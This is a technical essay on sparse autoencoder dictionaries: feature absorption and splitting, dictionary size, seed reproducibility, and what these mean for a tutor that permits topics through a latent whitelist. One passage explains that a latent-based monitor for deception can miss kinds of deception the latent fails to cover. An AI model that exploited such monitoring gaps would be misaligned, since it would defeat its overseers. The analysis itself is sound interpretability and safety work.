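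Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy has some exceptions. In another run, 5 per cent of the child's occurrences came without the parent. The parent's latent then had a value of 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. Merging now causes some reconstruction error, because the child's latent adds some of the parent's direction to inputs that don't contain the parent. *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs*, an earlier post on the same experiments, reports that whether absorption occurs in such cases depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty. A BatchTopK autoencoder trained on twelve features also showed clear absorption with no L1 penalty.

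### What the proof establishes

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss when one feature implies another. They consider a family of two-latent dictionaries indexed by a number δ, from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption:

- the parent's latent has encoder weights p − δc and decoder direction p;
- the child's latent has encoder weights c and decoder direction c + δp.

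On an input of p alone, the parent latent is 1 and the child latent is 0. On p + c they are 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder returns (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the penalty on a child case is 2 − δ. So as long as child cases occur, more absorption lowers the loss.

At δ = 1 the penalty in the proof is 1, while the calculation for "short" gave 1.41, because the proof lets the child's decoder direction grow to length √2. L1 autoencoders commonly fix every decoder direction at length one, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions to match. Under that constraint, the penalty on a child case is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which keeps falling from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, so the conclusion still holds, though the reduction is smaller.

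Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares dictionaries within one family, so it does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The proof also assumes perpendicular directions, features of equal strength and no bias terms. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* fills part of this gap by giving a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet. If a "labrador" latent is active only when a "dog" latent is active, and the two do not point in exactly the same direction, some small change to the dictionary will lower the loss. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain such a pair. Training can remove the pair by splitting "dog" into breeds, or by keeping a "dog" latent that is off for labradors. On this account, absorption is a form of splitting in which one of the resulting latents represents dogs that belong to none of the breeds with their own latents.

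That result concerns an idealised problem without an encoder, but it leads to a prediction about trained autoencoders. The paper checked about 14 million pairs of latents from a GPT-2 Small autoencoder and, on the kind of text used in training, found none that broke the condition.

### "Short" in Gemma-2-2B

The "short" example comes from layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents with an L0 of 59. To test whether the network uses a word's first letter, Chanin and colleagues gave it prompts that listed several words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose letter was missing. They scored the answer as the network's output for the correct letter minus its average output for the other 25.

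The researchers then tested "short", on which the latent for that word fires instead of the general one. They set the active latents to zero one at a time and recomputed the score, an ablation that shows how much the answer depends on each latent. Removing the "short" latent lowered the score by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

A latent for "short" presumably carries other information about the word too, such as its meaning, so the drop might have had nothing to do with spelling. To rule this out, the researchers removed the component of the "short" latent that lies along the direction a linear probe uses to recognise words beginning with S. Ablating what remained had no significant effect. The "short" latent therefore carried the spelling information, along the same direction that the general latent represents.

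That component is easy to overlook because its cosine similarity with the probe's direction is 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly on this word, so the two contribute similar amounts. Chanin and colleagues report that absorbing latents typically have similarities between 0.05 and 0.15, so a designer who searches the dictionary for latents pointing in a category's direction may well miss them.

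Shi and colleagues accept the experiment as evidence of absorption for one latent in one dictionary. To learn how common absorption is, researchers need to count such cases automatically.

### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues start from the latents that a k-sparse probe selects for a letter, so that an ordinary split such as "L" and "l" does not count against the dictionary. They then look for words on which all of these latents are off although a linear probe on the network's activations identifies the letter correctly. For each such word, up to 200 per letter, they estimate the ablation effect of every latent. They count an absorption when the latent with the largest effect points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is

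number of absorptions / number of words the linear probe identifies correctly

If the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words beginning with S and the method finds 200 absorptions among them, the absorption rate is 20 per cent. A whitelist entry listing all the main latents for S would refuse at least those 200 words.

The rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out cases where two or more latents share the absorbed direction, and cases where the main latents still fire weakly, which a threshold can turn into refusals. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the network has moved the spelling information to the position where it will give its answer, so ablation at the original word has no effect. The rate could also be too high. Shi and colleagues note that the researchers set the thresholds by hand and gave no estimate of false positives, although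 Chanin and colleagues say that a fairly wide range of thresholds gives similar results.

In the published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate rises as dictionary size grows and as L0 falls. Shi and colleagues put the highest mean rates at about 0.35. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every autoencoder they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They conclude that changing the size or sparsity is unlikely to solve the problem. A higher L0 reduces absorption, but the first-letter latents in such dictionaries tend to have high recall and low precision, so a designer who chose one would get fewer false refusals but more false permissions.

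*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that the benchmark SAEBench measures each latent's contribution to the probe's direction directly instead of using ablation, and so gives more consistent results across layers. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench's comparison of more than 200 dictionaries, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every architecture and worsened absorption for all but one. Each dictionary was trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones may have been less fully trained, which could explain part of the increase in absorption.

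Almost all of this evidence concerns spelling, an odd category because every word has a first letter and few passages are about it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) uses natural text to extend the test to ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. It reports two measures. Full absorption is how often all the main latents fall below a threshold while another latent explains a substantial part of the concept. Mean absorption also counts cases where the main latents are on but other latents make up part of the representation.

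| Network, autoencoder and task | Full absorption | Mean absorption |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK, first letters | 21.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral-7B, ReLU, first letters | 17.0% | 66.1% |
| GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK, ten concept families | 29.6% | 55.2% |

Full absorption is the closer of the two measures to a refusal and to the rate that Chanin and colleagues defined. On that measure, the first-letter results are consistent with a maximum near 0.35, and the 66.1 per cent for Mistral-7B is not evidence of a higher one. The third row suggests that absorption is at least as common for ordinary concepts as for spelling, but Dalili and Mahdavi were promoting their own architecture and tested the concept families only on GPT-2 Small. The results also vary between training runs. For TopK autoencoders, mean absorption over the ten families was 52.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 18 points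 across three runs, so two dictionaries trained with the same settings could leave a designer with quite different gaps.

Papers also differ in what they mean by absorption, which matters when comparing their figures. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a dictionary in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into one direction for fruit. This is nearly the reverse of the "short" case, because the general latent survives and the specific ones disappear. A whitelist entry for fruit would work well in such a dictionary, but an entry for apples would also let in pears.

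### Refusals that look arbitrary

None of these experiments involved a whitelist, so the consequences for whitelists are inferred from the mechanism. The simplest consequence is for an entry that names only the general latent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes absorption as the set of cases in a child concept on which the parent's latent is off. The entry wrongly refuses every case in that set. If such sets together make up a fifth of the permitted category, the entry's recall cannot exceed 80 per cent, however well the latent performs on the rest.

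The tutor has some protection because its entry permits a passage when the mathematics latent fires on any token. Missing a single word, such as "hypotenuse", does no harm if the latent fires elsewhere in the passage. The risk comes from child features that are present throughout a passage. If a latent for Pythagoras' theorem is active on every token of a worked example and has absorbed the direction for mathematics, the general latent could stay off for the whole example. One-line questions are also at risk because they contain few tokens on which the latent could fire.

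A pupil might then ask for the longest side of a right-angled triangle and be refused, then ask for the area of the same triangle and get an answer. The designer would count both questions as mathematics, but only the first topic has a latent of its own. Since common topics tend to get their own latents first, the general latent may fail on standard school material while still covering obscure branches of mathematics.

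This suggests listing the general latent together with the narrow ones, because it is most likely to cover the rare branches that the narrow ones miss. The combination works only to the extent that the designer can find the narrow latents, which is hard because they are only weakly similar to the general direction. Labelled passages that the entry wrongly rejects are a better guide than similarity, because the designer can look up which latents fire on them.

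Adding a narrow latent to the whitelist is safe if the child feature always implies the parent. If it only usually does, the whitelist will admit some text it should refuse. A latent for Isaac Newton might absorb part of the mathematics direction because his name often appears beside equations. Adding it to the whitelist would recover some refused derivations, but it would also admit the biography that the designer meant to exclude. Lowering the general latent's threshold recovers partially absorbed cases, but it also admits passages on other subjects that activate the latent weakly, and it can't recover cases where the latent is at zero.

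### Exceptions that let cases through

Suppose the school now asks that the tutor may help with mathematics, except examination questions. The designer changes the entry to permit a passage when the mathematics latent is above its threshold and the latent for examination questions is not. Absorption can leave either latent inactive when it should be active. The entry still refuses a passage if the mathematics latent is inactive, but it can now permit an examination question if the examination latent is inactive.

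The examination latent is also a general latent with narrower latents beneath it. If multiple-choice questions from past papers have their own latent, the examination latent may not activate on those questions.

| Passage | Mathematics latent | Examination latent | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exercise | On | Off | Permits | Yes |
| Examination question | On | On | Refuses | Yes |
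| Ordinary exercise, mathematics absorbed | Off | Off | Refuses | No, false refusal |
| Examination question, examination absorbed | On | Off | Permits | No, false permission |
| Examination question, both absorbed | Off | Off | Refuses | Yes, by luck |

The last row is correct only because two errors cancel. If the designer later fixes the false refusals by adding more mathematics latents to the list, some of the questions in the last row will move to the row above and get through.

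These errors can be hard to see in the entry's overall precision. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 mathematical passages are examination questions, and that each of the two latents independently misses 20 per cent of its cases. The entry then permits 720 of the 900 ordinary exercises and 16 of the examination questions. Only about 2 per cent of what it permits is permitted wrongly, which would pass most designers' limits, but the tutor answers 16 per cent of the questions that the exception was supposed to stop. That share could be much higher in use, because pupils who are refused will look for a wording that works.

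An exception is in effect a small blacklist inside the whitelist, and it brings back the weakness the whitelist was meant to avoid. A monitor that stops a system when a latent for a forbidden behaviour fires has the same weakness. Chanin and colleagues single out deceptive behaviour and bias as cases where people need confidence that a latent tracks all of its concept. If a latent for deception did not fire on one kind of deception, the monitor would miss that kind, and the examples that activate the latent most strongly would not reveal the gap.

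Where possible, the designer should therefore rewrite the exception as a narrower permission. Instead of permitting mathematics except examination questions, the entry could permit only exercises from the school's own textbook, if the dictionary has latents that identify them. Absorption would still cause errors, but if a latent failed to activate, a pupil would go without help on a permitted exercise and would probably report it.

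## Whether any dictionary size is the correct one

Splitting and absorption would matter less if they stopped at some dictionary size. A designer could then train a dictionary that large, find its latents for mathematics and ignore smaller dictionaries. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features". Many of these would fall into clusters whose members the network represents along similar directions because they have similar effects on its output. For example, features for full stops in different contexts would all make a space followed by a capital letter more likely. A dictionary too small to give each feature in a cluster its own latent returns a less specific feature that covers roughly the same cases.

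A small dictionary would then be a summary of a large one, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that finding the correct number of latents may matter less than it seems. This would help the tutor's designer, because a broad latent for mathematics would stand for a definite group of true features, and a larger dictionary would only list the group's members. But the conjecture is doubtful if small dictionaries omit features instead of summarising them, or if larger dictionaries never converge on a stable set of features.

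### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A unique set is the only one possible, so every training run should produce it. A complete set contains every feature that is needed, and an atomic unit does not break down into smaller ones.

If a dictionary's latents were canonical, two designers who followed the same recipe would get the same whitelist entry. The dictionary would be complete, so neither designer would find that it had no latent for geometry. Its latents would also be atomic, so both designers could permit one feature without permitting another bundled with it. Leask and colleagues devised one test for completeness and one for atomicity.

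### What a smaller dictionary leaves out

The completeness test, called stitching, moves latents between dictionaries trained on the same layer. The researchers add the contribution of latent j in a larger dictionary, f_j(x)d_j, to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction of x. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had the latent's information, and the sum counts it twice.

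Leask and colleagues worked mainly with their eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries. They could not try every combination of latents, so they sorted latents by direction. A latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7, and otherwise as a reconstruction latent. An earlier account of the work, by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for the step from 768 to 1,536 latents:

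| Effect of adding the latent | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |
| Total | 657 | 879 |

One novel latent in the larger dictionary responds to "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller dictionary respond to words like "suggest", "surely" and "protect", with a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where the novel latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10 per cent.

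Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and it identifies novel latents more reliably than duplicates. Nearly all the novel latents lowered the error, but so did 281 of the 879 supposed duplicates. Some of those 281 may have done so only by offsetting the L1 penalty, which tends to make latent values too low. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers had to set the threshold at 0.4. The share of latents counted as novel therefore depends on the threshold, but the smaller dictionary clearly lacks some information that the larger one contains.

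*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites Leask and colleagues for the claim that only one-third of the latents are novel when a dictionary doubles in size. For this pair, the share is 657 out of 1,536, or 43 per cent. The one-third figure probably comes from the summary at the top of Bussmann and Leask's post, which gives about 35 per cent without naming a pair of dictionaries, so it may be an average over several.

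Either figure can make splitting look more dominant than it was at this step. The larger dictionary has 768 more latents than the smaller one, and 657 of its latents are novel, so most of the extra capacity seems to have gone to new material. The other 879 latents cover material that at most 768 latents covered before.

A commenter under the post concluded that in any one dictionary, some features have already split too finely while others are still too rare to have a latent. The tutor's designer could face both problems at once, with algebra split across several latents and no latent for knot theory. Bussmann and Leask combined novel latents from dictionaries of several sizes, and one combination, with 40,214 latents, reconstructed activations better than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. The comparison is not quite fair, because the combined dictionaries use many more latents on each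 input. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

### Latents that combine features

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, the 49,152 vectors d_i from one of the large GPT-2 dictionaries. The second autoencoder rebuilds each vector from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E, and the latent for the Android operating system into those for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

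The meta-latents explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the directions. To check that the breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave the small language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly in 73 per cent of 1,000 sampled cases, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also pointed in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary dictionary of size 3,072, which suggests that large dictionaries partly recombine what smaller ones contain.

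However, nearly 45 per cent of the variance remains unexplained, so Einstein's direction may contain a good deal that the list of parts omits. The four wrong answers in the quiz were latents picked at random, so GPT-4o-mini could often succeed just by recognising the topic. Telling Einstein from Max Planck would have been a harder test. The second autoencoder also has its own dictionary size and sparsity setting, and different settings would presumably produce different parts. The experiment is good evidence that many latents in a large dictionary are composite, but it gives no reason to regard the 2,304 meta-latents as the atoms.

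Composite latents harm a whitelist when they replace the simpler latents that its designer wanted. A composite direction is not harmful by itself, because a whitelist entry depends on when a latent fires. The Android latent won't necessarily fire on San Jose just because its direction has a component for Californian cities.

Leask and colleagues explain how this happens with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. The sparsity penalty rewards this merger just as it rewarded merging "short" with "begins with S". But "short" always begins with S, whereas blue and square can each occur without the other. The dictionary may therefore have a latent for blue squares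 even if the network treats colour and shape as entirely separate.

An entry for blue things then needs three latents instead of one. In general, c colours and s shapes take c + s separate latents or c × s combined ones. If subjects and kinds of text combined in the same way, ten subjects and twenty kinds of text would take 30 separate latents or 200 combined ones. The single latent for mathematics would become twenty, one for each kind of text, such as textbooks, forum posts and examination papers. The tutor would refuse mathematics in any kind of text whose latent the designer failed to list.

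The stitching experiment also gave some evidence of composition, since certain latents in a larger dictionary closely resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and none of the very large dictionaries, such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. They are also unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and their methods do not identify the right size for a given task.

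### Where splitting would stop

A defender of the 2023 conjecture can reply that 98,304 latents is still far from unlimited. Dorrell (2026) analysed the unlimited case for dictionaries with an L1 penalty in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. One of the best solutions has a separate latent for every data point, and a short calculation shows why.

Take the algebra passage again, with a component of 3 along the direction for mathematics and 4 along the perpendicular direction for algebra. Dorrell writes the weight of the penalty as 2λ, so the penalty lowers the value of each latent in this example by λ. With λ = 1 and the decoder's constant term set to zero, the two possible descriptions compare as follows:

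| | Separate latents for mathematics and algebra | One latent along the passage's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Latent values | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| Length of the residual | 1.41 | 1 |
| Squared error | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty | 10 | 8 |
| Loss | 12 | 9 |

The residual is the part of the activation vector that the reconstruction misses. The single latent has a lower penalty and error, so a dictionary with spare latents does better by dedicating one to this passage. The same holds for any passage that activates two latents pointing in different directions.

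Dorrell also derives the point at which another latent stops paying. If a data point has a residual of length r, a new latent along that residual with a small value a changes the loss by

(r − a)² + 2λa − r² = 2a(λ − r) + a²

This is negative for small a only when r is greater than λ. Splitting therefore stops lowering the loss once every data point has a residual of length λ or less. The pair of latents in the table doesn't meet this condition, and the single latent just meets it. If a dictionary meets the condition and training has reached a local optimum, no dictionary of any size has a lower loss.

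The number of latents at which splitting stops depends on how the data are arranged. Two passages that lie in the same direction from the decoder's constant term can share a latent, even if one is much farther away. A passage within λ of the constant term needs no latent. The narrowest dictionary that reaches the optimum has one latent for each direction in which the remaining data lie. The person who trains the dictionary therefore affects where splitting stops by choosing λ and the training text, and neither choice has anything to do with which passages count as mathematics. With a larger λ, fewer passages need a latent, while new passages can add directions and so prolong the splitting.

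Taken literally, the conjecture therefore fails for this kind of dictionary, because a dictionary with no size limit can contain something close to a list of its training examples instead of idealised features.

Designers are unlikely to reach this limit in practice. At the limit, each input activates at most one direction, whereas the largest GPT-2 dictionary still used about 44 latents per input. Dorrell's analysis also leaves out the encoder, and a real encoder may be unable to produce the ideal latent values. The guarantee that training cannot get stuck at a worse solution requires N(N + 1)/2 latents for N data points, or about 500 billion for a million data points, a setting Dorrell calls unrealistic. But there is also pressure towards narrower latents at ordinary dictionary sizes.

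### The case for stable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend a version of the conjecture. They assume that each activation vector is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed set, and that the features occur in every combination and with freely varying strengths. They prove that no dictionary in the class they consider can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K latents at a time. For example, a single latent for the blue square fixes the ratio of blue to square, so it cannot exactly describe a square that is only faintly blue. In Dorrell's analysis, one latent per data point avoids this problem because the data are finite and the dictionary can grow to match them.

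Peng and colleagues' main result, the recovery principle, is that with the right sparsity setting, a dictionary smaller than the full set of features recovers the most common ones, and larger dictionaries keep these while adding rarer ones. To test this, they trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a close match in all five larger dictionaries.

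That figure somewhat overstates how well the latents persist, because after absorption a latent can keep its direction but stop firing on some of its cases. When Peng and colleagues compared latents by when they fired instead of by direction, 60 per cent persisted for one model and 66 per cent for the other. Even so, most latents of a fairly small dictionary survived a thirty-twofold increase in size, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all features keep splitting.

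They also predicted that broad latents lost to splitting would return in larger dictionaries. Their example is a latent for strings that begin with "a". The table gives its recall on four groups of those strings at three dictionary sizes:

| Dictionary size | "ab…" | "ah…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

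With 2,048 latents, three of the groups have their own latents, and the general latent misses most of the cases in those groups. With 131,072 latents, the narrow latents remain and the general one covers nearly everything again. A designer who stopped at the middle size would wrongly conclude that the broad category had permanently disappeared.

However, the dictionaries also differed in sparsity. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per text in the two smaller dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 at every size, the dip in the middle disappeared. In this case, an overly strict sparsity setting seems to have caused the split, so a designer who searches for the correct dictionary size may be adjusting the wrong setting. Chanin and colleagues similarly found that relaxing sparsity (raising L0) reduces absorption, although it also lowered precision.

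The theory does not remove the designer's difficulty, because the recovery principle requires the right value of K, which nobody knows in advance, although K could be somewhat off in simulations. The proof also guarantees the recovery of rather few features, though the simulations recovered far more. If feature frequencies fall with the square of their rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, so a dictionary 32 times as large would have fewer than six times as many guaranteed features. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, whereas most of the evidence that larger dictionaries absorb more comes from activations inside language models. They name those activations as a natural next test.

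### Whether two training runs agree

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on two one-layer networks that differed only in the random seeds used to set their starting weights. The typical latent in one dictionary had an activation correlation of 0.72 with the most similar latent in the other. The corresponding figure for neurons was 0.46.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied a stricter test by training autoencoders on the same network and text, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each for Pythia-160M, a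 small research model, shared 42 per cent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents per dictionary, the figure was 30 per cent.

One of the unshared latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so the unshared latents were not all noise. Its closest match in the other run was unrelated to those names. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in a given dictionary appeared in none of the others.

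Leask and colleagues report much better agreement for GPT-2 Small, where 94 per cent of latents had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. Their test was looser, since it compared only decoder directions and let several latents share a match. Their dictionaries also used an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found that such dictionaries agree more between seeds than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Newer designs such as TopK correct the L1 penalty's suppression of latent values, but they seem to make the choice of latents more arbitrary.

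Agreement also fell as dictionaries grew, but the number of shared latents can rise even as their share falls, so this does not necessarily count against a conjecture that large dictionaries converge. Thirty per cent of 131,072 latents is about 39,000, and 42 per cent of 32,768 is about 14,000, though these figures come from different networks and do not establish a trend. If a network has far more features than the dictionary has latents, two runs could agree on the common features and each learn a different sample of the rare ones, which Peng and colleagues' theory allows. The low agreement therefore shows that none of these dictionaries is unique or complete, but it leaves open whether the dictionaries are drawing on a fixed set of features.

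Some of the disagreement comes from too little training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so a low reconstruction error does not show that a dictionary's latents have settled.

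More training may not help where the features are crowded together. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 known features, of which 80 had well-separated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. A latent for one of the other 20 had only about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run, although the region those latents occupied was more consistent across runs than chance would predict. Many sets of directions describe the same plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set a run returns.

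If mathematics has a well-separated direction in the tutor's network, most runs should find a latent for it. If it occupies a crowded region, any single latent there depends partly on the random seed, and only a group of latents that covers the region is likely to recur across runs. The designer can get some idea of which case applies by training the dictionary with two different seeds and checking whether the two mathematics latents fire on the same passages.

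## Whether splitting shows something about concepts or about the method

Mathematics latents from two dictionaries can activate on different passages even though both dictionaries describe the same network. Perhaps the network has no fixed boundary around mathematics, and each dictionary gives a boundary at one resolution. Or the network may have a stable boundary that sparse autoencoders fail to find. The difference matters to the tutor's designer because a better method could recover the boundary only if it exists.

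### The argument in premises

The case against a fixed boundary goes as follows:

1. The latents that cover a category change their boundaries with dictionary size.
2. Latents reflect distinctions that the network itself makes.
3. No dictionary size is privileged.
4. Therefore, the network's concepts have no boundary apart from a resolution.

The base64 and San Francisco latents support premise 1. Premise 3 rests on Leask and colleagues' failure to find an autoencoder size that gives canonical units. Peng and colleagues' work on stable features is a reason to doubt premise 3, but we can assume for now that it is true. The remaining questions are whether premise 2 is true and whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

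Premise 2 is trivially true in a weak sense. The encoder computes every latent from the activation vector x, so if a latent fires on one passage and not on another, the two vectors must differ. This is true even of a dictionary with random weights. A stronger version is that the difference affects what the network does next, such as which words it predicts. The argument requires a still stronger version, that the network has a feature with the same boundary as the latent. Otherwise, a shift in the latent's boundary is not evidence about the boundaries of the network's concepts.

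### Dogs and labradors

Suppose a network represents every dog with one direction and adds a second, perpendicular direction for labradors. The network then preserves the hierarchy, but Dorrell's result on nested latents implies that an optimal dictionary could not reproduce it.

Take two latents with values z₁ and z₂, and let m₂ be the average of z₂ over all inputs. Let θ be the angle between their decoder directions. If latent 2 is off on at least some inputs, Dorrell's condition for this pair is that

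−cos θ lies between the lowest and highest values of (z₂ − m₂)/m₂ on inputs where z₁ = 0.

If a pair breaks the condition, a small adjustment to the dictionary lowers the loss. For example, suppose latent 1 stands for dogs, and latent 2 is 1 on 2 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest, so m₂ is 0.02.

| Latent 2 | (z₂ − m₂)/m₂ while "dog" is off | Cosines the condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| "Snow", which occurs independently of dogs | −1 to 49 | Any |
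| "Cat", which never occurs with a dog | −1 to 49 | Any |
| "Labrador", which occurs only with a dog | Always −1 | Only 1 |

A cosine of 1 means the two latents point in the same direction. In the imagined network the directions are perpendicular, so the cosine is 0. A dictionary with both latents therefore cannot be optimal, and training will tend to split or absorb "dog".

The dictionary would therefore lose its fully general "dog" latent whether or not the network had a general feature for dogs. A split is about equally likely in both cases, so observing one is at most weak evidence for either. Dorrell likewise concludes that feature splitting probably isn't evidence against networks encoding hierarchies.

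A small dictionary can also distort the network's features. Dorrell derives a similar condition for whatever a dictionary leaves out of its reconstruction. If the dictionary has a "dog" latent but no labrador latent, the optimal "dog" direction tilts towards the labrador direction, even when the two are perpendicular in the network. The "dog" latent then mixes dogs in general with one common breed.

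Dorrell also tested a GPT-2 Small dictionary, trained on English web pages, on other kinds of text. No pair of latents broke the condition on English Wikipedia, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. In French text, for instance, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a latent for words like "as" was active. The network and the dictionary were the same throughout, so the absence of nested pairs on English text reflects how training fitted the latents to that text.

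The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. It shows only that a split is uninformative about hierarchies, not that networks have them.

Splitting can occur even when the data contain no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Makelov and colleagues (2025) in which the data form two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so there are only two features to recover. Yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents for every penalty weight up to about 7. The comparison assumed unlimited data, so the larger dictionary did not gain its advantage by memorising a sample.

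The number of latents devoted to a direction can also be a poor guide to whether a trained network uses it. Shi and colleagues cite Braun and colleagues (2024), who studied the direction along which activations varied most at one point in a network. Changing the component along that direction had no functional effect at positions after the first token. An ordinary dictionary still devoted 593 latents to the direction, while a dictionary trained to preserve the network's output devoted two.

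### Next words and shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues offer the best evidence on the other side. In their one-layer network, they could calculate how much each latent raises the score of every possible next word. The finer latents for the word "the" in technical prose favoured different nouns.

| Latent | Dictionary size | Words it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| "The" in mathematical prose | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
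| Machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The autoencoder's training doesn't use the network's predictions, so comparing where a latent fires with which words it makes more likely is an independent check. Bricken and colleagues ran a version of this check at scale by having the language model Claude describe each latent from the text that activated it. A model then used the description to judge whether the latent should make a given word more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for neurons and 50 per cent for guessing.

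The latents might still have reflected patterns in the training text that would show up even in an untrained network. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their network and trained a dictionary on the shuffled network's activations. Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognisable context, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

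These results support premise 2 in its middle sense: the trained network treats algebra differently from machine learning, and the difference affects its predictions. But the results don't show that the network has a separate feature for "the" in machine-learning prose. Suppose it has one direction, u, for "the" in technical prose and another, v, for machine learning as a topic. In a one-layer network, a direction's effect on word scores is roughly linear, so a latent pointing along u + v changes the scores by roughly the sum of their effects. That latent would also raise the score of "dataset" after "the", even though the network represents "the" and the topic separately.

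The shuffling experiment shows that interpretable latents depend on the network's training, but it does not compare a broad latent with its narrower successors. It also relies on human readers, who can find patterns in meaningless directions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators saw sets of sentences that scored highest along a direction in the older language model BERT. The annotators found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, about the same as for the network's own coordinates, but in only 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets. This problem affects Bricken and colleagues' result less, because their readers mostly failed to find patterns in the shuffled network.

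A stronger test would change the narrow latents one at a time and check whether they have different roles in the network's computation. Shi and colleagues found no study that had established this for the GPT-2 Small property spread over at least ten latents.

### True features or composites

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the finest latents are the true features. In 2024, Demian Till proposed instead that the fine latents are composites of a smaller number of atomic features, and that the sparsity penalty produces these composites.

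Split latents tend to point in similar directions, which both the conjecture and the composite hypothesis can explain. The network may store features with similar effects close together, as the conjecture proposes, or the latents may be composites that share parts. For example, if u, v and w are perpendicular unit vectors, the composites u + v and u + w have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain u. The meta-latents that Leask and colleagues found are evidence for the composite hypothesis, but they left almost half the variance unexplained.

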